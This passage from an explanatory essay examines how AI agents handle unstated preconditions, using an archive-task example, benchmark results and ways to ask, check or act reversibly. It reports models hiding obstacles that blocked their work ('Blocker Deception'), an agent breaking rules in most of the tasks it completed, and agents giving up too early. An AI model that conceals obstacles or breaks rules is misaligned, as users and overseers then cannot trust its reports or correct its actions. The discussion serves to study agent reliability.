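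The table also shows why a true kernel isn't enough to decide whether the agent should go ahead. K₁ can be true even when the reports are drafts and half of the people on the mailing list have left the company. The original guarantee was only that the remaining actions would reach the goal as written, and a short written goal leaves out most of what the user cares about.

### Conditions that agents assume

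An agent that neither checks a condition nor mentions it has in effect assumed it. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a test in which such assumptions hurt an agent's performance. Lim and colleagues took their 97 banking tasks from this test. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 linked documents, and an average task requires 18.6 of them and 9.5 tool calls. The names of some tools appear only in the documents and end in random digits, so an agent can't guess them.

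Lim and colleagues summarise the main causes of failure that the benchmark's creators found:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions | about 23% |
| Missing the best combination of products across several documents | about 14.5% |
| Ignoring an unstated order of steps | about 5% |
| Trusting what the user claimed | about 4% |

For example, the agent must resolve a customer's disputes before it raises the credit limit. A customer who asks for both doesn't have to mention this hidden order and may not know about it.

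Trusting the user differs from the other causes because the agent acted on a customer's claim about the account when it could have checked the account with a tool. The search failures are similar, since the agent settled on an early guess when it could have found the relevant document. McCarthy warned that a default conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. An agent that stops searching early will seldom find the facts that should change its conclusion.

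The 23% combines slow searching with unjustified assumptions, so it isn't a rate for assumptions alone. The 4% is a share of failures and depends on how often the simulated customers say something false. The models are also about a year old. GPT-5.2 did best with searching, solving 25.5% of tasks. When the researchers put the required documents in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 39.7%. Every model therefore failed more than half of the tasks, even with the written rules in its prompt.

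### Conditions left to the model's judgment

An agent can instead judge for itself whether an unstated condition holds. Lim and colleagues provide some evidence about when this works. They gave one version of their agent three short "skill files", which explained in ordinary language how to conduct the conversation, carry out banking procedures and search for information. Such files can state when an action is appropriate, what must come first and which arguments it needs. The version without them had to work this out from the bank's documents and its general knowledge.

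Averaged over five models, the files did not raise the share of tasks solved. They were neutral or harmful for four of the five models when the agent already had exactly the right documents in its prompt, but neutral or helpful for four of the five when it had to rely on an imperfect search.

Lim and colleagues then looked only at tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. The agent with the skill files solved 42.4% of these when both agents had the right documents, and 62.7% when both had to search. They conclude that written procedures substitute for information the agent lacks but add little to information it already has.

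The files made the arguments in write calls more accurate in all ten combinations of model and search method. They did not increase the number of tasks solved overall, probably because a typical task requires eight separate changes and a single mistake fails it.

### Conditions turned into questions

Before an agent can ask a useful question, it has to recognise that it doesn't know the answer and can't work it out. McCarthy discussed this in 1977. If someone asks you whether the President is sitting or standing right now, you say you don't know, and you won't try harder if they tell you to think about it, because you can tell that you need outside information. Likewise, a robot that can't open a safe should look for the combination once it has concluded that reasoning won't reveal it.

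To reach that conclusion, McCarthy suggests that the program select the knowledge that seems relevant and then check whether more than one answer is consistent with it. In the archive task, the user's request is consistent with both archiving the unaudited reports and leaving them out, so rereading it won't settle the question. The selection is a guess, though, and an agent that overlooks an earlier message about unaudited reports will ask a question the user has already answered.

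Boutilier's formula for the value of a check also applies to asking the user a question. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the user wants the unaudited reports left out, and a wrong guess would take someone ten minutes to repair. Asking saves two minutes of repair on average, so it is worthwhile if the user needs one minute to answer. At a 5% chance, asking saves only half a minute, so the agent should proceed without asking and mention its choice afterwards. If the link would expose confidential figures, the agent should ask even when the chance is small.

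An agent can leave some questions until later. McCarthy observes that an experienced air traveller rarely asks in advance how to get from one flight to the next, because the information will be available at the airport when it is needed. Likewise, an agent can create the folder before it knows which reports to move, but it should find out who may read them before sending the link.

How far an agent should trust a user's answer depends on what the condition is about. If the user says that the unaudited reports should stay where they are, the agent should accept that, because the condition is about what the user wants. If the user says that ARCHIVE is empty, the agent should check. The agents in τ-Knowledge that trusted customers' claims treated statements about the bank's records as if they were statements of preference.

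A fair test of whether an agent asks about missing details has to include tasks where asking is unnecessary. One way to build it is to take complete instructions and remove a necessary detail from half of them. An agent that always asks would catch every missing detail, but it would also interrupt users whose instructions were complete, so evaluations have to report separately how often an agent asks when a detail is missing and how often it asks when none is.

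Tests with impossible tasks need the same balance. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, includes some tasks that nobody can complete, for example because they ask for a feature the software doesn't have. An agent passes these only by declaring them infeasible, so an agent that gave up on everything would pass all of them and fail the rest. In the telecom tasks used to test JevAct, agents often gave up too soon, transferring the customer to a human before trying every remedy.

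### Obstacles that the agent doesn't report

An agent may also discover that a condition is false, work around it and not tell the user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

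The omission does harm even if the agent's workaround was sensible. Suppose one of the ten quarterly reports is missing and the agent archives the other nine. If the agent says that one is missing, the user can look for it or tell the finance team. If it only says that the archive is ready, the user assumes that all ten reports are there, even though the agent knew otherwise.

The newer models did worse, which suggests that greater capability does not remove the problem by itself. However, this result comes from only two tests. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the newer models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

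A harness could produce part of the report without relying on the model, because it already receives every error message and could attach a list of failed calls to the agent's final answer. The list would include harmless errors that the agent had since corrected, and it would omit a search that ran normally but found nine reports instead of the expected ten.

### Conditions caught through their effects

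If nobody can check a condition in advance, its failure may still show up afterwards. An email to an old address may bounce, and the Monday script may stop with an error. Reading back the effects of a tool call catches some of these failures, but only if someone has specified which effects to look for. For example, the agent can confirm that ten reports are in ARCHIVE and never find out about the chart for the board.

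The delay also makes the cause harder to find. By Monday, the agent's session has ended, and the person who maintains the script may not know that anyone moved the files. A record of what the agent changed would help that person trace the failure, much as the office robot could trace Sylvia's refusal of a book to an earlier delivery. Thielscher's rule about accidents would help less, because rerunning the script would produce the same failure without revealing why.

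This approach is acceptable when the failure is visible, someone will see it in time, and the damage is small. A missing chart meets these conditions if a colleague notices it before the board meeting. But if the wrong people receive salary records, there may be no error for anyone to notice.

### Reversible actions and trial runs

No precondition check can protect against conditions that nobody could list, but an agent can reduce the harm they cause by choosing a reversible action. In the archive task, it could copy the reports instead of moving them. The Monday script would then keep working, even though neither the user nor the agent had thought of it.

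Each substitute has its own conditions. Copying requires enough disk space, and it leaves two versions of every report, so a colleague may later correct the wrong one. Copying also fails if the user wanted CURRENT to be empty. Making the link read-only and setting it to expire in a week limits the damage from a mistake, but cancelling the link doesn't erase a file that someone has already downloaded. Like any reversible action, sharing the link can be undone in practice only if someone notices the problem in time.

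The agent can also try the action where a mistake would do no harm. Before moving anything, it could list the files it would move and the people who would gain access. It could also send the link to the user first, and the user might notice the salary records or the missing report. This uses knowledge the user has but would never have thought to write down. It is often easier to recognise a mistake in a concrete list than to state every condition in advance.

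Fritz describes XFRM, a robot planner that responded to an unexpected event by simulating several ways the rest of the plan might unfold. The more simulations it ran, the more likely it was to find a problem. If a fault appears in 10% of possible futures, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once, and 22 runs have a 90% chance. XFRM's designers did not investigate how many runs were enough.

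Running a simulation more times won't reveal a hazard that it leaves out. If the simulated company has no Monday script, moving the reports will succeed in every run. A trial on a copy of the real system can reveal some of these hazards, because the copy can contain things that nobody described. But the copy may still lack the mailing list's real members or the script on somebody's laptop.

### Common sense or a written record?

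One view is that capable models will supply the unstated conditions themselves, as people routinely do when they follow instructions. A manager who asks an assistant to archive some reports doesn't add that the building must not be on fire, and a list of every such condition would be too long to read. McCarthy wanted programs with this kind of common sense, and language models have far more of it than the logical systems of his time.

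Some evidence supports this. Qwen3.8 seems to make fewer false assumptions when repairing software than older models did. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer nearly all the preconditions and effects of artificial office tools from their documentation and records of use. On average, skill files did not help the banking agents when they already had the right documents.

The opposing view is that nobody can audit a condition that exists only in a model's reasoning, if it exists there at all. When an agent shares a folder without incident, the user can't tell whether it considered the folder's other contents or was lucky. A written precondition lets someone see what the check covers, test it and correct it after an accident.

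Evidence also supports this view. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in most of the Toolathlon tasks it completed, and a count of finished tasks would not have shown this. The omissions by GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are a similar problem, because a user who reads only the final answer can't see which obstacles the agent met.

Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of condition. An agent can infer from general knowledge that a shared folder exposes its contents, but not that this bank settles disputes before it raises credit limits or that a script reads CURRENT on Mondays. Even a stronger model has to learn such local facts by reading a document, probing the system or asking a person. The skill files helped in this situation, when the agent's search had not reliably supplied the bank's rules.

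The qualification problem limits auditing. No list of preconditions can be complete, so an organisation that refused to let an agent rely on any unstated condition could not let it act at all. It can require written checks for the conditions it knows about and cares most about, such as who may read salary records, and leave the rest to the model.

Asking the agent to state its assumptions before it acts reveals some of its judgments. For the archive task, it might write that it is treating the reports as final, that it is including the unaudited ones, and that it has not looked at the older files in ARCHIVE. A program could check the third item, and the user could correct the other two. The list would still omit the Monday script if the model had never considered it. The agent's actions might also differ from the list, as actions often differed from declared plans in the tests by Oota and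 colleagues, so a program would have to compare the list with the agent's tool calls.
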